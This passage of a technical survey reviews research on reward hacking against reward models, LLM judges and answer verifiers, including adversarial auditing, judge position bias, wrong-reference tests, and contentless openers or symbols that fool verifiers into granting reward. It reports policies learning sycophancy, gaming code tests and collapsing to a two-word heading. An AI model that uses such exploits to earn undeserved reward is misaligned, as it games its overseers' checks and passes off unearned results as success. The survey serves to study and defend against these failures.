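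A policy in training doesn't have 512 chances to edit each answer, so slowing an attack down may be enough to help. The benefit for policies was modest. A judge compared policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each type of reward model. It preferred the policy trained with the retrained reward model in about 46% of cases and the other policy in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties.

For reinforcement learning, the most relevant test is to find the behaviours that a policy exploits, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy again. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In clinical counselling, training against the original reward model raised the share of replies opening with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing experiment, almost every story ended up containing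 the word "galactic". Retraining the reward model on the behaviours they had found did not prevent reward hacking.

This is the most direct evidence that retraining on the errors already found isn't enough to make a reward model safe to optimise. The counselling reward model and prompts are private, so other researchers can't easily repeat that part of the work.

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, keeps searching while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards, looks for an undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward, and adds a description of it to a list of penalties. A judge then checks all new answers against the current list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each match. Dynalize removes penalties that no longer apply.

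After 200 steps, the counselling policy scored 3.80 on an external benchmark with Dynalize and 3.37 without it. For stories, the scores were 60.5 and 54.8. Dynalize also helped when the policy trained against the retrained reward model. But even with penalties, both policies finished below their best scores of 3.92 and 62.1, so the method only reduces the decline.

### A detector alongside the reward model

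In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector. They train a policy, the Hacker, to get high rewards without being detected, and a small network, the Auditor, to detect it. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. Its negative examples are Hacker answers that score higher than the human-preferred answer and whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

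When the real policy trains, its reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how sharply a low $A$ reduces the reward, and the team used 2 or 3. With $\gamma=2$, a reward of 0.9 falls to 0.71 if $A$ is 0.89 and to 0.04 if $A$ is 0.21. The rule needs positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

The study also compares this gating with retraining, including a reward model retrained on the Hacker's own answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

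| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Standard PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker data | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Rate of gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers undid about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, but less than half of the increase in test gaming. It also left helpfulness almost 9 points lower than standard PPO did. The Auditor did better on every measure.

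Beigi and colleagues conclude that a retrained reward model is a "one-time fix" that the policy eventually gets around. The experiment by Baldo and colleagues supports this. The table doesn't, because it measures the same three behaviours before and after retraining, so the remaining sycophancy could come from old errors that retraining only partly corrected. The Auditor doesn't adapt during policy training either, since its weights stay frozen. Its advantage may come from its access to the internal activations. Good and exploitative high-reward answers had almost identical average rewards (0.91 and 0.89), but the Auditor's estimates were 0.89 and 0.21.

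An Auditor detects some unforeseen errors better than others. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits, and those trained on length exploits could detect sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random good answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is guessing.) Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. A developer would probably need Hacker data from each domain that differs greatly from the others.

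### Choosing between search and rewriting

Rewriting answers takes much less compute than searching for ones the reward model scores wrongly. Rewriting a few hundred answers and training on them takes some calls to a language model and a short fine-tuning run. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary reward model and policy training, because each round trains a new attacking policy and a new reward model. Adversarial Reward Auditing took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. REFORM doesn't train an attacker with reinforcement learning, but it needs a source of good and bad answers and has to retrain the reward model completely.

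Search is better at finding errors that nobody expects, such as high scores for nonsense, but Adv-RM can miss a large class of errors, those that its two reward models share. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ both overrate long answers, a longer answer raises the score from $R_2$ and so lowers the attacker's reward. The search then moves away from long answers and doesn't expose the bias. This is especially a risk when both models are trained on the same preference data, as they were in the synthetic experiments. Named rewrites are better suited to familiar biases such as length, so a developer with enough computing power should use both methods. Training the second reward model on different data would also help.

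The two search methods can both add unnatural text to the training pairs, but the risks differ. Adv-RM puts strange answers only on the rejected side, so the reward model may learn little more than that gibberish is bad. That is still useful if a policy would otherwise drift towards gibberish, and the 1,000 pairs are a small part of the data. REFORM also puts strange text on the chosen side. A garbled refusal can then be preferred to a fluent harmful answer, which is sensible for a safety filter but could teach a reward model to give less weight to good writing. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the starting policy doesn't write garbled text and that training keeps the new policy close to the starting one. Their argument is reasonable for best-of-N but less reassuring for long reinforcement learning runs, which give the policy more opportunity to drift.

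Retraining on failures can also make a model too cautious. *ARES* (2026), which searches for safety failures and merges the resulting preference pairs with ordinary data, includes a test for refusals of harmless requests. Developers who add many refusals as chosen responses should run a similar test, because accuracy on harmful prompts doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless ones.

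## Swapping answer order and varying references for judges

A judge that compares two answers reads both in one prompt, so it may have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. Pairwise preference models can have this bias too, but scalar reward models can't, because they score each answer separately.

Zheng and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed and better. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's. On pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Even people would struggle to tell some of these pairs apart, so the rates overstate how inconsistent the judges are on ordinary pairs.

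RewardBench stores the better answer first in every pair, which can hide a judge's position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% unless the evaluator shuffles the order, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes did in *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

### JudgeLM's three augmentations

An early attempt to remove position bias through training came from Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*. They collected about 100,000 prompts with pairs of answers and had GPT-4 score both answers and explain the scores. GPT-4 judged each pair once with a reference answer and once without. They then fine-tuned Vicuna models on these judgments, using three augmentations:

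- Swap augmentation targets position bias. The developer exchanges the two answers, their scores, and the answer numbers in GPT-4's explanation. If the original scores are 9 and 6, the swapped example has 6 and 9.
- Reference support targets knowledge bias, meaning errors that arise because the judge lacks a fact or has learned it wrongly. The developer adds a reference answer and uses the judgment GPT-4 wrote with that reference.
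- Reference drop targets format bias, meaning that a judge works well only with the prompt format used in training. The developer removes the reference from a random share of examples and uses the judgment GPT-4 wrote without it.

When reference drop removes the reference from a prompt, the label has to change too, because GPT-4 scored most examples differently with and without a reference.

Adding the swapped copies makes the first answer win as often as the second, so position no longer predicts the label. But swapping doesn't correct GPT-4's mistakes. On the validation set, GPT-4 changed its verdict in about 14% of pairs when the answers were swapped. If GPT-4 preferred an answer only because it came first, the swapped copy still labels that answer as better, and the judge learns to prefer it in both positions.

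### What the augmentations achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested each augmentation on a 7-billion-parameter judge with 3,500 training examples. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both answer orders.

| Training examples | Reference in the test prompt? | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | No | 75.87% | 73.45% |
| Without references, with swapping | No | 76.51% | 78.89% |
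| With references | Yes | 80.15% | 81.23% |
| Without references | Yes | 73.09% | 67.75% |
| With references | No | 75.69% | 73.40% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.86% | 77.13% |
| Reference drop | Yes | 80.35% | 81.24% |

Swapping raised consistency by 5.44 percentage points, but agreement rose by only 0.64 points, which could be chance on 5,000 validation pairs. Much of the bias also remained, with the judge favouring the first position on 15.34% of pairs, down from 19.83%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave almost the same consistency (78.25%) and better agreement (78.89%). However, swapped copies need no extra labelling, so a developer has little reason to leave them out.

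A judge trained without references did worse when given one, and its bias towards the first answer grew. A judge trained with references but tested without them did about as well as one trained without them. Reference drop produced a single judge that did at least as well in both formats as the two specialised judges.

All these figures measure agreement with GPT-4's verdicts, although Zhu and colleagues say they checked and re-annotated the validation set. The largest judge, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 89.03% of pairs, but with human labels on only 75.18% of pairs from another test set. The benefit of references is also uncertain, because GPT-4's verdicts may be easier to predict when it is given a reference.

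### A judge can be consistent and wrong

Selecting judges by their consistency across answer orders can lead a developer to choose a less accurate judge. If the longer answer is better in six of ten pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer is 100% consistent but 60% accurate. Another judge might be right in both orders on seven pairs and pick whichever answer comes first on the other three. It is only 70% consistent, but 17 of its 20 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 85%.

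Repeatability is an even weaker guarantee, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues asked judges the same questions several times. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, yet they had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in the study.

### Position bias in 2026

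Some recent judges have almost no position bias, but others still have a lot. Norman and colleagues presented pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how much the first position's win rate differed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

The gap between flips towards the first position and flips towards the second can understate instability, because the two kinds of flip cancel out. When JudgeLM wrote its explanation before its scores, the gap shrank from 13.11 points to 4.50, but consistency rose by less than a point.

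Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, separate position from preference with a statistical model. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y. Let $\theta$ be its preference for X and $\beta$ its preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing X over Y are

$$\ell_{XY}=2\theta+2\beta \quad\text{(X first)}, \qquad \ell_{YX}=2\theta-2\beta \quad\text{(Y first)}$$

Adding the two equations isolates $\theta$, and subtracting them isolates $\beta$. A single order gives only the sum $\theta+\beta$, so it can't separate the judge's preference for X from its preference for the first position.

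The judges in the study returned only a letter, so the team estimated $\beta$ from verdicts on 1,000 pairs of news summaries. The last column follows from $\beta$ and ignores ties.

| Judge | Pairs where it picked the first position both times | Pairs where it picked the second position both times | Estimated $\beta$ | Chance of picking the second of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | 55% |
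| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | 99% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary in the second position in both orders on 79% of pairs, so a verdict from a single order is very weak evidence of which summary is better. Yet Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for the same model on MT-Bench. The prompt may explain some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues told the judges to output a single letter, with no room for reasoning. The summaries may also have been harder to tell apart than the MT-Bench answers.

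Even the direction of the bias can change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in that experiment, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. A developer therefore has to measure position bias with the prompt and type of answer the judge will handle.

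### Training a judge to compare its own analyses

Training a judge to assess its own reasoning, like training it on swapped data, can make it less sensitive to answer order. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReflectRM*. For each pair of answers, the judge wrote eight analyses, each ending in a verdict. If only some of the verdicts were right, the team paired an analysis that led to a right verdict with one that led to a wrong verdict, and trained the judge to prefer the first. They mixed one such example with every four ordinary preference examples.

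At inference, the judge again writes eight analyses. It compares the one it generated most confidently with each of the other seven, then decides the verdict by a vote among the analyses that win these comparisons.

Qin and colleagues count a pair toward "positional consistency" only if the judge is right in both answer orders, whereas JudgeLM's measure also counts pairs that the judge gets wrong both times.

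| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| Trained on preferences only | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| Trained on preferences and analyses | 61.7% | 62.5% |
| With the voting procedure as well | 64.5% | 63.7% |

A judge can improve on this measure by becoming more accurate, more consistent or both. A rough calculation can separate the two, because accuracy in a random order equals the share of pairs right in both orders plus half the share right in only one. On the four benchmarks with figures for both random-order accuracy and pairs right in both orders, the smaller judge's share of order-dependent verdicts fell from about 34% to 19%, while the share it got wrong in both orders rose from about 10% to 14%. Its verdicts became much more stable, but some became consistently wrong. For the larger judge, the order-dependent share fell only from about 27% to 24%.

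### Training on swapped data or asking twice

Training a judge on data with the answer order swapped reduces its position bias on average, and each comparison still takes only one call. However, this training does not guarantee that a particular verdict is unaffected by answer order.

Asking the judge twice, once with each answer order, doubles the number of calls and doesn't change the judge itself. In Zheng and colleagues' version, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and conflicting verdicts become a tie. This prevents the final verdict from favouring either position, but a biased judge may produce many ties. With this procedure, *WARP* (2026) reports tie rates of 46% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, though some of those ties may be genuine. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have produced ties on at least 79% of the news summaries.

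*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that judging each pair in both orders, and calling a tie when the verdicts differ, lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better. It concludes that the procedure discards correct verdicts, which is true, but the judge gave those verdicts in only one of the two orders. If a judge flips on 20% of pairs, a single random order gets about half of them right by luck and the tie rule gets none, so measured accuracy falls by about 10 points. A tie is reasonable when comparing two models over many prompts, but it is little help when a developer needs to choose one answer.

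If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds from the two orders loses less information than the tie rule. Suppose the judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when it comes second. The tie rule returns a tie because the preferred answer changes with the order. The two log-odds are 2.2 and −0.4, and their average, 0.9, corresponds to a 71% chance that X is better. This correction assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders.

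A developer can train a judge on both answer orders to reduce the number of conflicting verdicts, then query it in both orders to expose those that remain. Neither step helps when the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders.

### Replacing the reference with a wrong one

Giving a judge a reference answer assumes the judge will use it, but a judge that learned the answer in training can grade correctly without the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by supplying wrong references. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced the reference answer, Gianluigi Buffon, with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, a random person who isn't a footballer.

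They wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and another to match the replacement, then paired each candidate with each reference. The judge had to decide whether the candidate agreed with the given reference, even if that reference was false. The table gives accuracy with the original reference, then with the replacement. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly "who" questions.

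| Judge | SciQ, random replacement | SciQ, plausible replacement | PopQA, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% | 98.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% | 99.5% → 86.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% | 99.7% → 97.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% | 99.7% → 99.3% |

The judges mainly erred by rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected both candidates would have an accuracy near 50%. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would score close to zero, so GPT-4o seems to have taken the reference into account but still rejected the false answer.

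When the replacement matched what the judge already treated as correct, the drop almost disappeared. This suggests that the errors came from the conflict with the judge's knowledge rather than from difficulty following the format. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the weakness, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen had much smaller drops.

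Lee and colleagues used these examples only to test existing judges, but the design would also make good training data. Across the four combinations, each candidate and each reference appears once with a "correct" label and once with an "incorrect" label, so the judge has to compare the two to predict the label. The same approach could extend to verifiers, which always receive a reference. Partial references would need separate examples, because a correct answer may contain facts that an incomplete reference leaves out.

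If such training makes a judge always follow the reference, the judge will mark a correct answer wrong whenever the reference is wrong, and it will no longer use its own knowledge to flag the error.

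## Training verifiers on empty, altered and reformatted answers

Many verifiers accept answers with no content, which should be easy to reject. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. The policy received a reward of 1 when the verifier judged that its response agreed with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

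During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the same two-word heading, the kind that normally comes before a solution. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The verifier accepted about 90% of these responses.

### Why verifiers accept answers without content

Two kinds of input fool verifiers: bare symbols, such as punctuation marks, and openers that announce a solution without giving any of it. Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these inputs on three maths datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and two that cover many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). On average, LLaMA3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Rates for single inputs on single datasets were sometimes much higher. GPT-4o accepted one opener on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, and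 Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an empty answer on 57.7% of MATH questions.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. A correct solution would match the reference, so the model would answer yes whatever the response contains. Lee and colleagues saw something similar with false references, where judges also relied on their own knowledge.

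When the question was removed from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which supports this explanation, at least for maths. But on NaturalReasoning the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also be causing false positives there.

More computation at inference doesn't reliably reduce false positives. Zhao and colleagues asked verifiers to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

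### Adding first sentences as wrong answers

The remedy is to train a verifier on answers that start and then stop. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 existing training examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then made extra examples in four steps:

1. Draw 20,000 of the questions at random.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step.
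3. Keep only the first sentence of each solution.
4. Label every one of these sentences wrong.

For a question about donations by 40 students, the first sentence only states the task, which is to find the mode, median and average. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples produced a verifier called Master-RM-7B. The added data contains none of the ten test inputs.

The labels are correct only if the first sentence doesn't contain the answer. This is usually true of long problems, but a model may solve a one-step problem in its first sentence, and the procedure would still label that sentence as incorrect. A developer could reduce this risk by discarding any first sentence that contains the reference answer.

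A verifier had already been trained from the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, so comparing the two verifiers separates the effect of the added sentences from that of ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell gives the average false positive rate over the ten inputs, then the highest rate for any single input.

| Dataset | Untuned 7B model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With added first sentences |
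|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0%, 15.7% | 0.1%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2%, 23.2% | 5.2%, 11.5% | 0.7%, 2.9% |
| GSM8K | 12.8%, 25.4% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1%, 31.0% | 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| AIME | 3.9%, 8.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| All | 12.6%, 31.0% | 1.1%, 11.5% | 0.1%, 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Some of that drop may be due to the prompt, because the untuned model was given a different prompt from the two fine-tuned models. The result is still striking because the labels came from the same 72-billion-parameter model that accepts contentless answers so often. Presumably the ordinary data contained few such answers for it to mislabel.

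Training on the added sentences removed most of the remaining false acceptances, almost all of which were on NaturalReasoning. On the maths datasets, the ordinary verifier's false acceptance rate was already at or near zero, so a developer who only verifies maths answers would probably gain little. The benefit extended beyond openers to empty answers, even though all the added examples were sentences. On NaturalReasoning, acceptance of an empty answer fell from 11.5% to 0.1%.

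A larger version, Master-RM-32B, did worse on NaturalReasoning, with an average of 3.6% and a worst case of 5.4%. No 32-billion-parameter verifier was trained on the ordinary data alone, so the effect of the added sentences at that size is unknown.

### The effect on ordinary answers

Adding 20,000 examples with the same label could make a verifier reject too many correct answers. Zhao and colleagues checked for this on VerifyBench, a human-annotated benchmark that measures how accurately verifiers judge whether a response agrees with a reference answer. Its answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short texts, and it has a separate hard set.

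| 7B verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| With added first sentences | 94.45% | 84.40% |

The added sentences lowered accuracy by 0.55 points on the main set and raised it by 1.9 points on the hard set. The published scores are all multiples of 0.05 points on the main set and 0.1 points on the hard set, which suggests that the sets contain about 2,000 and 1,000 items. If so, the changes amount to 11 and 19 items, and either could be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy therefore seems to have hardly changed.

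A bigger gap is that Zhao and colleagues report no policy trained against Master-RM. Its false positive rates suggest that it would have prevented the collapse, but they didn't repeat the run with Master-RM. They also leave open whether verifiers accept phrases that normally come late in a solution, such as a statement that the result has been checked.

### Hiding the target from the model that reads the answer

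Developers can also limit what the verifier sees. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for questions about images, grading the policy against a checklist of criteria written for each question. Suppose one criterion is that the response gives the time on a clock, and the target is 10:45. A language model extracts the time stated in the response, and a short program compares it with the target.

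The extracting model sees neither the target nor the image, so it can't copy 10:45 from the reference or read the clock itself. If the response contains only a plan to read the clock, there is nothing to extract. A judge that sees a text reference but not the image checks criteria that a program can't, such as whether an explanation means the same as the reference.

The scoring rule also reduces the reward for partial answers. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and an answer that fails an essential one gets zero reward, as does one that repeats endlessly or mixes languages. Without this rule, a policy could make up for a wrong answer by satisfying several of the additional criteria.

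In audits of failed responses, Yu and colleagues found that program checks and hidden targets reduced false positives without making scoring less accurate. They also trained policies from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets. Their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, 76.4 to 78.1 and 77.4 to 78.2, compared with rewarding only the final answer. These gains can't be credited to robustness alone, because a checklist also gives the policy more detailed feedback than a single verdict.

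### Correct answers that verifiers reject

A verifier that rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero, so a developer also needs to know how often it rejects correct answers. The usual cause is notation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier* (a different team from those behind RRM and DynaCF), give an example in which a question asks for the result of alternately taking square roots and squaring, starting from 8. The reference answer is $2\sqrt2$ and the response ends with $\sqrt8$. These are the same number, and so are several other forms:

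$$\sqrt8=\sqrt{4\cdot2}=2\sqrt2, \qquad \frac{4}{\sqrt2}=\frac{4\sqrt2}{2}=2\sqrt2, \qquad 2^{3/2}=2\cdot2^{1/2}=2\sqrt2$$

A program that compares characters rejects all three alternatives. The decimal 2.828 is harder to judge because it is only approximately equal, so the right label depends on the precision the question requires. The wording of the question can also change the label of an exact answer. If the question were "simplify $\sqrt8$", the response $\sqrt8$ would have the right value and still be wrong. Removing the question from the prompt, which worked so well against answers with no content, can therefore cause new errors.

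*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports how often verifiers accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong maths answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Verifiers built from language models tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On the MATH-500 test set, one of them accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

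### What each kind of error does to training

The harm from a wrong rejection is easiest to see in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many projects use with verifiers. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and measures how far each reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average reward $\bar r$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

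$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

If the advantage $A_i$ is positive, training makes the response more likely. If it is negative, training makes the response less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the question above. One ends in $2\sqrt2$, one in $\sqrt8$, and six are wrong. A good verifier accepts the first two, and each gets an advantage of 1.62. A strict verifier accepts only $2\sqrt2$, which gets an advantage of 2.47, while the other seven get −0.35 each. Training with the strict verifier discourages the correct $\sqrt8$ as much as the six wrong answers. If no response had used the reference's notation, the strict verifier would have given all eight a reward of zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

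Gupta and Joshi describe the combined effect with a simple formula. Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate, $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers the verifier rejects, and $r^*$ the reward a perfect verifier would give (1 or 0). If the errors are random, the average reward $\tilde r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The term in brackets is the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer. With the MATH-500 rates, it is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If it is above zero, random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower the final accuracy.

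The formula doesn't cover errors that a policy can learn to trigger. In a controlled study cited in the survey, a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword reduced the policy's true accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Wrong rejections usually do less damage. In another study, correcting them during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### CompassVerifier's three augmentations

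CompassVerifier targets both kinds of error and focuses mainly on cases that are hard to label. Liu and colleagues collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 language models and discarded those on which three small verifiers agreed, because they were too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest using several prompts. The 54,420 responses on which its verdicts agreed became the basic training examples. People labelled hard cases, most of which went into a 2,817-item test set called VerifierBench (not to be confused with VerifyBench).

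Each example has one of three labels: correct, incorrect or invalid. Invalid covers responses that are cut off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer, as well as questions that are themselves faulty. Liu and colleagues then added data in three ways:

- Formula augmentation teaches the verifier to recognise equivalent notation. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a reference answer in one to three other forms, and an algebra program checks that they are equal. This produced 18,118 examples.
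- Error-driven augmentation starts from mistakes that verifiers make. Experts reviewed 5,000 examples and wrote down why each verdict had failed, and Liu and colleagues grouped the reasons into types. From these, DeepSeek-V3 generated 24,294 new examples. In one type, a response picks the right multiple-choice option but then adds the text of a different one, and should count as incorrect. In another, the response starts with a wrong answer and corrects it, and should count as correct.
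- Prompt variation rewords the grading instructions while keeping the verdict. It also alters the responses, for example by cutting off part of a long chain of reasoning. JudgeLM's reference drop had a similar purpose, to stop a judge depending on one prompt format.

The ablation covers the first two. It uses the 7-billion-parameter verifier and reports accuracy on VerifierBench, averaged over four subject areas.

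| Training data | Accuracy | Gain over basic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic examples | 84.0% | |
| With formula augmentation | 86.7% | 2.7 points |
| With error-driven augmentation | 86.4% | 2.4 points |
| With both | 87.5% | 3.5 points |

By a rough calculation, each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain from either augmentation alone is probably real, but the 0.8 points that error-driven data adds to formula data could be due to chance. The two augmentations overlap, probably because several of the error types involve equivalent notation or units.

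The test also favors the error-driven data, because the error types came from human annotation of the same collection that supplied the test set. Liu and colleagues made sure no test item occurs in the training data, but the training data still targets the kinds of mistake the test contains.

VerifyBench-Hard is a more independent test. CompassVerifier-7B scored 88.1% on it, and Master-RM-7B scored 84.40% in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts, but the comparison is probably fair because they got nearly the same result (82.4% and 82.50%) for the verifier with ordinary fine-tuning. CompassVerifier seems to be better on hard ordinary answers, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it on the contentless inputs that Master-RM was built to reject.

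The CompassVerifier paper doesn't measure the effect of prompt variation separately, so the evidence for it is indirect. With VerifyBench's prompt in place of the paper's own, CompassVerifier-7B stayed above 86%, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 78.5% to about 63%. Two other families of fine-tuned verifiers failed to follow the new instructions at all.

### Verifiers as rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained policies from Qwen3-4B-Base, using different verifiers to supply the reward. They removed questions with whole-number answers, leaving answers that can be written in more ways. They report accuracy on three maths tests, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

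| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.7% | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | 8.9% | 7.2% | 63.1% |
| 7B verifier with ordinary fine-tuning | 17.4% | 16.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 19.6% | 15.4% | 81.6% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 21.2% | 17.3% | 82.2% |

The policy trained with Math-Verify finished 17 to 20 points behind the others on MATH-500, even though Math-Verify also graded the final tests. This is probably because Math-Verify rejected correct answers during training, which is the main fault of rule-based checkers. The policies trained with model-based verifiers differed much less from one another. No run used a CompassVerifier trained only on the basic examples, so the table doesn't show whether the augmentations produced a better policy.

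The result for Qwen2.5-32B is also surprising because Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models of this size accept answers with no content more often than the 7-billion-parameter version does. Yet this policy didn't collapse, and it did about as well as the rest.

### When a policy finds the weakness

A policy can only exploit a weakness if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this with the false positive rate into a quantity they call exposure. For a given pattern, such as an opener,

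$$\text{exposure}=N\cdot\hat p\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses in each training step (256 in their experiments), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit the pattern, and FPR is the verifier's false positive rate for it. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect per step. If the policy writes a pattern 4% of the time and the verifier accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 6.1. If the verifier accepts another pattern 90% of the time but the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is 0.7.

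Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including symbols, gibberish, openers, bare claims of correctness and instructions aimed at the verifier. They found only 19 cases of these patterns in 174,760 responses from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In three control runs against a vulnerable verifier, no pattern became common within 300 steps. To study exploitation, they had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data.

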